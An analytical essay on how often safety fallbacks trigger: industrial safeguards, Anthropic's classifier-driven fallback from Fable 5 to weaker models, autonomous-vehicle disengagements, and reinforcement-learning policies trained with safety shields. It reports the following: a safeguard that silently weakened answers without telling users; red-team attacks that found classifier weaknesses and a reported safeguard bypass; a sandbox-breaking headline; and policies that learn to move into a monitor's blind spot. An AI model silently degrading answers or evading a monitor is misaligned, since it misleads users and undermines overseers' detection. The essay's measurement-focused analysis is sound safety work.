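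Neither survey compared bypassing with how often a safeguard stopped the machine, so the evidence that nuisance stops cause bypassing is indirect. The results by device type even count against this link. In the first survey, in 2004, respondents said that workers seldom bypassed light curtains and laser scanners, the kind of sensors that trigger many protective stops. In the follow-up, 15% said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed a group of devices that includes light barriers, compared with 45% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV attributes the lower rates to people finding these devices less of a hindrance.

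Workers may also have less visible ways to disable a scanner. Apfeld and colleagues warned that their inspectors were more likely to notice a missing switch than a software change, and on a modern robot someone could shrink the stop zone. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings.

In the follow-up, 63% of respondents also chose troubleshooting and clearing faults as the tasks that most often led workers to bypass safeguards, ahead of setup and repair. This suggests that a clumsy policy could encourage bypassing as much as an oversensitive monitor does, because every jammed part gives someone a reason to reach into the machine. When asked what would help, 72% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from machinery.

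## Content filters and fallback to a weaker AI model

A filter on an AI model has to judge what a piece of text could be used for, whereas a robot's scanner only has to measure how far away a person is. The same question about a virus may come from a nurse, a student or someone planning an attack. Most published statistics on such filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and nearly all are its own measurements.

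### How a request changes hands

The filter consists of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and look for particular kinds of content. A classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers, and it can also check the answer as the model writes it. If the classifier flags either one, the system refuses or sends the request to a less capable model.

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, normally falls back to a weaker model when its classifiers are triggered. Fable 5 is the policy, the classifiers are the monitor, and the fallback at launch was the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Vetted organisations can use the same model with some of the filters removed, under the name Claude Mythos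 5.

This fallback lets the task continue, unlike a parachute or a protective stop. Opus 4.8 can explain a lab result or fix a bug, and Anthropic considers it less dangerous because it can give an attacker less help. The only effect of a false trigger is therefore often a somewhat worse answer.

The switch is latched, like some of the aircraft systems described earlier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation then, the classifier may fire again, so one question can produce several triggers. The classifiers also scan files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

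Developers who build their own software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer.

Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's safeguards originally weakened answers to requests for certain kinds of help with developing AI models, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and, as Willison reports, changed the system so that these requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too. While the safeguard was hidden, outsiders couldn't count how often it triggered, and anyone testing the model on such requests would have blamed the weak answers on Fable 5 itself.

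### Why two stages produce fewer false triggers

Running a good classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing, while a lightweight one makes too many mistakes to be used alone to block exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which alone determines whether to block it. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only use some extra computing time.

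As an invented example, suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. The screen flags 99 of them, along with 10% of the harmless ones. If the screen blocked everything it flagged, it would refuse about 100,000 harmless exchanges. Instead, it sends flagged exchanges to the second classifier, which fires on 0.5% of the harmless exchanges it receives and 95% of the harmful ones. The system therefore blocks 500 harmless exchanges, or 0.05%, and 94 harmful ones. The second classifier by itself would have caught 95 harmful exchanges, so the system misses one more with the screen than without it.

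The benefit over running only the stronger classifier is less clear. If that classifier would wrongly block 600 of the million exchanges, and the screen flags 500 of those 600, adding the screen prevents only 100 false triggers. It prevents more when the two stages make different mistakes. In the final version of the system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers pick up partly different signals.

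In an earlier version, the screen used about a third as much computation as the second stage and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average exchange therefore used 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much computation as it would have if everything had gone to the second stage. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

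### Two rates for the weapons filter

These classifiers had a much narrower job than Fable 5's. They looked for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the first published rate. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's Claude.ai chat service, adding the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 conversations. This was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been close to zero or considerably larger.

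Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-stage successor in a *shadow deployment*, in which a classifier runs on real traffic and records what it would have flagged without blocking anything. The successor flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic says the deployment covered a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 use and describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries.

The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. The first is a change in the share of conversations with a refusal. The second includes everything the classifier flagged, harmful or harmless, and appears to be a rate per exchange. A conversation can contain many exchanges, so a rate per exchange would tend to be lower even if the filter had not improved.

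A filter can also trigger less often because it misses more attacks. Anthropic paid people to attack both systems, and they found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against a version of the older design, but only one in 198,000 attempts against the final one. If the new filter were no better than the old one, attackers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result favours the new filter but isn't conclusive, and the rewards and test questions also changed between rounds.

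### From exchanges to sessions

Under the conversion used earlier, a trigger rate of 0.05% of exchanges equals about 4.9% of sessions if each session has 100 exchanges and the triggers are independent. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The two figures are similar by coincidence, because Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects and the session length used here is invented.

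Converting Fable 5's per-session figure to a rate per exchange requires the average session length, which Anthropic did not give. If exactly 5% of sessions contained a trigger, the rate would be 0.05% per exchange with 100 exchanges per session, but 1% with five. The switch to Opus complicates the conversion further, because Fable 5's classifiers cannot fire again until the user switches back.

### Fable 5's filters since launch

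Anthropic has adjusted the filters several times since June. It has usually published the change in the trigger rate, not the rate itself.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
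| 1 September | Fable 5.1, narrower cybersecurity classifier | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company chose to launch with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. The fallback rate therefore varied widely between users, even though the average was under 5%. Someone who wrote code or edited letters might never have seen a fallback, while a biology student would have seen one for almost every biology question.

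An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 with the filter on. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

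The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% is not very informative by itself because it depends on the mix of subjects. The filter blocked more school biology questions than virology questions, but the test does not establish that it was stricter on school biology. With 15 questions on each subject, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The results are consistent with Anthropic's description of a filter that blocked nearly everything biological.

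**July.** Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass one of the safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The under-5% figure predates this change, and Anthropic does not appear to have updated it.

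In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should allow, asking experts to comment, and retraining the classifier on new examples. Users could then get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the fallback model, which for biology was by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research.

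In August, Anthropic described the 85% drop as covering all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as covering fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be true only if such requests caused nearly all the biology fallbacks, because the filter continued to block research questions. If they had caused 80% of biology fallbacks, an 85% drop among them would have cut the total by 68%.

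The effect on all fallbacks, including those for cybersecurity, depended on the product. A footnote to the August announcement reportedly puts the overall drop at 67% on Claude.ai and 7% on the developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both and nothing else changed, biology's earlier share of fallbacks was

$$\frac{67}{85} \approx 79\% \text{ on Claude.ai} \qquad \frac{7}{85} \approx 8\% \text{ on the developer platform}$$

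The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the 85% figure is the same across products. Even if the update had removed every biology fallback on Claude.ai, biology must have caused at least 67% of the fallbacks there. The difference between the products is plausible because the filter responds mainly to what people ask, and people using a chat service ask about their health more often than software developers do at work.

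**September.** Some of the 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions came from a change in what Anthropic allows. The earlier filter blocked both searching for software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. Users can now have Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model. Allowing vulnerability searches would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

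The change also shows how loosely people use the term "false positive". The system card for Fable 5.1, the model's main safety document, applies it to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". But Anthropic also deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Under the system card's definition, a school biology question blocked in June was arguably not a false positive. Anthropic's August announcement still called such blocks false positives, which is the more useful meaning for users who want an answer.

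In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude.ai and two of Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

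Multiplying the successive reductions gives a rough estimate of how much blocking has fallen. Biology blocks would be at 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of their launch level, and cybersecurity blocks at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of their level before September. This assumes that the products and the kinds of request were similar each time, which is doubtful. The estimate doesn't give a current rate, because the size of July's increase is unknown and "under 5%" was only an upper limit.

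Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, though the trigger rate alone can't confirm this.

### Misuse that the filters miss

Some evidence on missed hazards comes from a separate system that Anthropic has run since June. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system asks Claude after each answer to judge whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. The system can alert a person this way, but it doesn't stop the answer or trigger a fallback.

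On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier ranked as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. Zhang and colleagues say that the self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% figure doesn't measure how much misuse escapes both systems, because it counts only conversations that the stronger classifier caught.

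A false-positive rate of 1% would be hard to accept in a filter that blocks people. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in 100,000 conversations the self-assessment would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be false. The flags can still be useful for deciding which conversations to review first.

### What false triggers cost

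Security professionals were among the first to complain, because much of their ordinary work resembles an attack. SC Media reported that several, including Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive security research team at IBM, had described Fable 5 blocking harmless tasks.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many users were convinced in July that Anthropic had brought back a less intelligent Fable 5. An outside benchmarking company found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself.

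A block can also do more damage in automated work than in a chat. The blocks in the 120-question test arrived as error messages, and according to the test's write-up, one such error could halt a larger job in which several AI agents depend on each other.

Since September at the latest, Anthropic has charged users for requests in biology, distillation and AI development that are blocked before the model starts answering, but not for such requests in cybersecurity. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. The company must therefore have estimates for each category, but it does not appear to have published them.

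Benchmarks show most clearly how much performance is lost to the fallback, because testers can score the same questions with and without it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, collects results from June. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly science questions.

Another tester, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice, once counting the answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5's filter blocked them. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points. The filter barely affected general work, but without the fallback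 it made the model much less useful for some sciences.

For longer tasks, the fallback may be a poorer substitute. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents on long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, though those tasks may also have been harder. The Batch says that the filter intervened on about 35% of tasks, but the overall pass rate of 22.0% implies a share closer to 15%, so the two figures may measure different things.

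Anthropic has published one comparison, on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap of 5.1 percentage points is probably due mostly to the filter and otherwise to random variation between runs. paddo points out that these were not cybersecurity tasks.

According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The design is meant to limit the harm from such attacks, because the weaker model can give an attacker less help, but a trigger should still not be counted as a prevented attack.

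### Other developers and online platforms

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has used this design. When it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it routed requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI does not appear to regularly publish how often this happens. Developers more often publish refusal rates on fixed sets of test prompts, which have the same weakness as the 36% above because they depend largely on the choice of prompts.

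Social media companies have run automatic filters for much longer and on far more content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. A platform can estimate that rate from the share of automatic removals it reverses on appeal.

An error rate based on appeals can be very misleading. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 25,000 posts. It could report an error rate of 2.5%, but that would be right only if every unappealed removal was correct. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the true error rate would be 50%. The real figure is probably in between, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

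Such a rate is the share of triggers that were false, while Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that set off a trigger. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the two-stage filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless exchanges, yet 500 of its 594 triggers, or 84%, were false. A platform's 2.5% therefore can't be compared directly with a chatbot's 0.05%.

### When users interrupt AI agents

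People who use AI agents for long tasks can also act as the monitor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how often users of Claude Code, its programming agent, interrupt the agent while it works. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%.

Experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval each time in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for beginners, so they had not lost confidence in it. A beginner who approves every step has less need to interrupt, because refusing a step has the same effect. Someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt when it goes wrong. Counting interruptions but not refused approvals would therefore make beginners look more trusting.

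Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone would be weaker evidence that the agent had improved, because staff might have stopped checking its work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would leave out most of the times work stopped for a human decision.

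## What a trigger rate says about the system underneath

When a fallback triggers less often than it did a year ago, the obvious explanation is that the policy has improved. The same drop can also come from easier conditions or from a change in the monitor, as a short formula shows:

$$\text{trigger rate} = h \cdot d + b \cdot f$$

Here *h* is how often the system meets a hazardous situation, one in which the policy would do harm if nothing stopped it, and *d* is the chance that the monitor detects it. *b* is how often the system meets a harmless situation, and *f* is the chance that the monitor fires anyway. Correct triggers occur at a rate of *hd* and false ones at a rate of *bf*. The trigger rate does not include missed hazards, which occur at a rate of *h*(1 − *d*).

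*h* depends on the policy as well as the surroundings. An icy junction is hazardous for a policy that takes it too fast, but not for one that slows down.

### Four ways to get from ten takeovers to eight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test car meets 5 hazardous situations and 600 awkward but harmless ones in every 10,000 miles. Its safety driver takes over in 80% of the hazardous situations and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes 4 + 6 = 10 takeovers. A year later the rate is 8. Any of these changes would explain it:

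| Change | New values | Correct triggers | False triggers | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first year) | | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Better policy | *h* = 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Easier roads | *h* = 4, *b* = 480 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Less cautious driver | *d* = 76%, *f* = 0.7% | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Less attentive driver | *d* = 40% | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The car with the better policy and the car with the less attentive driver have identical logs, each with two correct triggers and six false ones, but the second car is six times as likely to run into trouble that nobody stops.

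*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may fall because drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car is the same. Drivers can also change which kind of disengagement occurs. In Google's California data for 2014 to 2019, *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) found that disengagements started by the software had almost stopped, while those started by drivers continued at a steady or slightly rising rate. The software may have improved, but drivers may also have learned to recognise trouble and take over before the software could hand them control. In that case, disengagements started by the software would have fallen even if the software hadn't improved.

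### Reviews, replays and fixed routes

Reviewing each trigger separates the correct ones from the false ones, which is enough to identify the less cautious driver in the table but not to tell the better policy from the less attentive driver. That requires either examining the driving in which nobody took over, for instance by searching a sample of it for near misses, or staging hazards on a test track and counting how many the driver catches. Driving the same routes each year, with the same instructions to drivers, keeps the surroundings roughly constant, so a change in *h* mostly reflects the policy.

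Waymo has published the most detailed replay results. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. Waymo replayed every disengagement in its simulator. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, a second model estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. In simulation, 29 disengagements led to contact, fewer than 0.1% of the total.

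These two figures imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo counted every switch out of autonomous mode here, including routine ones, so most were not false alarms. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, report that Google simulated the 69 driver takeovers it had classed as necessary for safety in its first California report, and 13 of them, or 19%, would have ended in a collision. The company's software and test areas had changed by 2019, but this share is probably so different from the later one mainly because it covers only takeovers classed as necessary for safety.

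The Phoenix data also allow a rough estimate of how well the drivers caught hazards. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts, including one during a small number of additional miles without a driver. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a takeover can seldom prevent. Excluding rear-end collisions leaves 27 simulated contacts and 4 actual ones, so the drivers averted about 87% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. With so few events, the true share could be from 70% to 96%, and the estimate also depends on Waymo's own models of how people react.

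### How much a count varies by chance

The number of triggers varies from year to year even if nothing changes. If triggers occur independently at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A company that expects 100 disengagements will usually get between 80 and 120.

Applied to the last California reports, this gives the following 95% intervals.

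| Company and year | Disengagements | Interval for the count | Interval for miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2023–24 | 103 | 84–125 | 1,690–2,500 |
| Nuro, 2024–25 | 244 | 214–277 | 570–735 |
| Waymo, 2024–25 | 174 | 149–202 | 16,600–22,400 |
| Zoox, 2024–25 | 20 | 12–31 | 39,300–99,300 |

Nuro's rate per mile rose by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, and its two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the increase. Zoox's rate is very uncertain because it is based on 20 events, but its interval is still well separated from Waymo's, so chance is a poor explanation for that gap too.

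The intervals are too narrow if triggers cluster, as they would if a car drove past the same confusing roadworks every day. If Nuro's disengagements had always come in groups of four, the intervals for the counts would be about twice as wide. That would give roughly 1,470 to 3,340 miles in the first year and 520 to 860 in the second, which still don't overlap. So something changed at Nuro beyond chance variation, but the intervals can't show whether it was *h*, *d*, *b* or *f*.

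If a system travels *n* miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n* events per mile. Engineers call this the *rule of three*. It works because, over a distance where three events are expected on average, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. By this rule, Tesla's 12-mile test drive without a disengagement in 2019 was compatible with a rate as high as one every 4 miles.

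The rule requires enormous distances for rare events. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

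Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they cover 275 million miles in under 16 months, though 8.8 billion would still take them about 42 years. Crashes are common enough to study much sooner. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, compares crash rates using about 50 million driverless miles. But the cars drove those miles after Waymo had deployed them, so Kalra and Paddock's point about proof before deployment mostly still holds.

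In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on an engineering mailing list, a researcher who has reworked the problem objects that Kalra and Paddock's method considers only a car's mileage. In practice, nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road, and test miles then add to that confidence. This approach is more realistic, but its conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start, and the researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

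Measuring a trigger rate takes far less driving than measuring a crash rate. A precision of 20% still requires 96 events, but at Nuro's latest disengagement rate a company would collect them in about 62,000 miles. This makes disengagements a useful substitute for crashes if the two rates rise and fall together.

### Whether disengagements predict crashes

The earliest studies mostly measured whether accidents increase with miles driven, not whether cars with more disengagements per mile have more accidents per mile. Dixit and colleagues compared monthly accidents with monthly autonomous miles in California between September 2014 and November 2015, and found a correlation of 0.73. For running totals the correlation was 0.98, and *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found 0.986 with data up to the end of 2016. Because both totals can only go up, a correlation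 close to 1 is almost guaranteed.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, came closer to a test. They analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in 1.1 million miles, again in California. Overall there was one accident for every 127 disengagements, but the ratio varied widely between companies:

| Company | Disengagements per accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
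| Waymo | 18 | 25 |
| Cruise | 20 | 14 |
| Nissan | 135 | 1 |
| Delphi | 572 | 1 |

The overall average is nearly meaningless because Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together reported 64% of the disengagements but drove only 0.4% of the miles and had no accidents. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study's average of one accident per 178 disengagements, which may have the same problem.

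Data from Cruise and Waymo, the two companies with enough accidents to compare, support a link between disengagement rates and accident rates. Cruise averaged one disengagement every 35 miles and one accident every 715 miles, compared with every 2,285 and about 42,400 miles for Waymo. Cruise's disengagement rate was roughly 65 times Waymo's, and its accident rate was roughly 59 times Waymo's. But at the same ratio of accidents to disengagements, Delphi would have had about 30 accidents and Nissan about 7, and each had one. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation partly to companies classifying disengagements differently. Most of Cruise's driving was also in San Francisco, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the effect of difficult streets from the quality of the software.

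Trigger rates are probably only weakly linked to crash rates, partly because many crashes involve no trigger beforehand. *Examining accident reports* covers 26 accidents. The software handed over control by itself in none of them and reacted in only three, by braking. About 62% were rear-end collisions, mostly with another driver hitting the test car. The policy could hardly have prevented some of these, and neither could a better monitor. According to an article republished by Consumer Watchdog, Cruise once reported more crashes than disengagements in two successive months.

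*Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic* modelled three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without a crash, and a crash without a disengagement. Software failures and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. The study concludes that disengagements are part of how these cars stay safe, which is plausible, since a successful takeover prevents a crash that would otherwise have followed. But the model leaves out miles driven without either event, so it can't show whether a higher disengagement rate goes with a higher crash rate.

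A proper test would follow one company over many software versions on similar streets and check whether its disengagement rate in one period predicted its crash rate in the next. None of these studies did that, and outsiders would have trouble doing it now. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily shares the mileage needed to calculate crash rates and other companies do not.

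### Policies that come to depend on a filter

The formula treats the policy and the monitor as separate, but engineers sometimes train a policy with its safety filter already running. In *reinforcement learning*, a policy tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Some of these actions would wreck a real robot, so a filter replaces them with safe ones. The policy may then earn full reward for proposing to drive into a wall, because the filter turns the robot away every time.

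*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the idea, describes two places to put such a filter, which it calls a shield. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the policy replaces its unsafe choices. Only the second arrangement produces overrides, so the trigger rate under the first is zero however badly the policy would behave without the shield.

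Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether policies come to depend on their filters. They trained 880 policies on three simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They varied the learning algorithm, the type of filter and whether the policy lost reward whenever the filter intervened, and repeated each combination with ten random starting points. Then they ran the finished policies with the filter on and off. These are the average success rates for one algorithm and one type of filter:

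| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter. Within the same row, some of the ten policies needed it and others did not, so dependence was partly a matter of luck. Dependence was less likely with a penalty, though in 2D docking the penalty also made the policies less successful with the filter on. The pendulum policies probably did not become dependent because the ordinary reward already favoured staying upright, far from the limit that the filter enforced.

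The most consistently successful method was to train the system without a filter and penalize it for breaking the safety limits. That is fine in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft. Where training has to be safe throughout, the paper recommends a filter with a penalty.

A penalty also complicates the trigger rate, because a policy can avoid the penalty by evading the monitor as well as by avoiding the hazard. If the monitor has a blind spot, the policy can keep its reward by moving into it, which lowers *d* but leaves *h* unchanged.

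Adding the filter only after training causes the opposite problem. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that policies trained with a shield outperformed those given one later, whose strategies could conflict with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which policies unaware of a filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. A policy trained without a filter may therefore trigger it more often than a policy that learned to depend on it, yet be safer when the filter is off.

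The 2025 paper proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, but it doesn't show that the filter will rarely trigger. In two papers from autumn 2026, policies also learn to work with the filter. *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the task reward, so the policy adapts only because interventions change what it achieves. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that its policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, and that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already concluded that a shield's guarantee holds only if the shield keeps running after deployment.

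In some systems, the fallback is in control most of the time. In one variant of *Learning When to Act*, the policy could choose how hard to push a pendulum but not how long to wait between pushes. The filter fired on 80.6% of steps, so the simple backup controller was in effect balancing the pendulum.

The starkest result is in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, where Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared space without hitting each other. When they used a standard learning algorithm and kept a safety filter on throughout training, the policy collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was off. They give two reasons. The filter turns many different proposed actions, some safe and some not, into the same corrected action, so the algorithm credits the unsafe ones with the safe result. And because the filter works, the robots almost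 never get close to a collision during training, so they don't learn what to do when they are.

Their remedy, which follows from both reasons, is to train the policy only on actions the robots carried out, while also training it to copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions. When each robot sensed only its surroundings, these policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes run without the filter. By the rule of three, that puts the collision rate in such scenes below about 1 in 600. But when the robots could observe the whole scene, the same method produced collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

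A low trigger rate is still informative about a policy trained this way, as long as it is low over a long enough period. If the filter never fires during an hour, removing it would have changed nothing in that hour. But a rate that seems low per step can mean a trigger on most journeys, and without the filter, each of those triggers could lead to a situation outside the policy's training.

### When users set the rate

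With content filters on AI models, *h* and *b* depend mostly on what people ask. A classifier that reads requests before the main model answers would fire on the same requests whichever model was underneath. The trigger rate of a classifier that reads the answers depends partly on the model, because when the model itself declines a harmful request, there is nothing to flag.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter fires on 40% of biology questions and 0.1% of everything else. If 2% of requests concern biology, it fires on about 0.9% of all requests. If biology's share doubles when the university term starts, the rate rises to about 1.7%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter reportedly cut fallbacks far more on its chat service than on its developer platform, probably also because people ask different things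 on each.

A fixed set of test prompts serves the same purpose here as a fixed test route. Running the same prompts on each new version shows whether the filter has changed, but not whether it still works against people who are trying to get past it. They reword their requests until one succeeds and then share the wording, so *d* can fall even when the filter, the model and the results on the test set stay the same.

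## From trigger rate to accident rate

A system with a safety fallback can have an accident because the monitor misses a hazard, because the fallback fails after the monitor fires, or because the fallback does harm when nobody needed it. Adding these together gives the accident rate:

$$\text{accident rate} = h(1-d) + h \cdot d \cdot q + b \cdot f \cdot k$$

The letters *h*, *d*, *b* and *f* have the same meanings as in the trigger rate formula. *q* is the fallback's probability of failure on demand, and *k* is the chance that an unneeded fallback causes harm.

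Missed hazards, *h*(1 − *d*), include a cyclist the safety driver doesn't notice. Failed fallbacks, *hdq*, include a parachute whose line breaks, and harmful false triggers, *bfk*, include a drone stopping its motors in mid-air because of a faulty sensor. The formula counts a scraped bumper the same as a death, and it leaves out accidents that the policy did nothing to cause, such as a lorry hitting a parked robotaxi.

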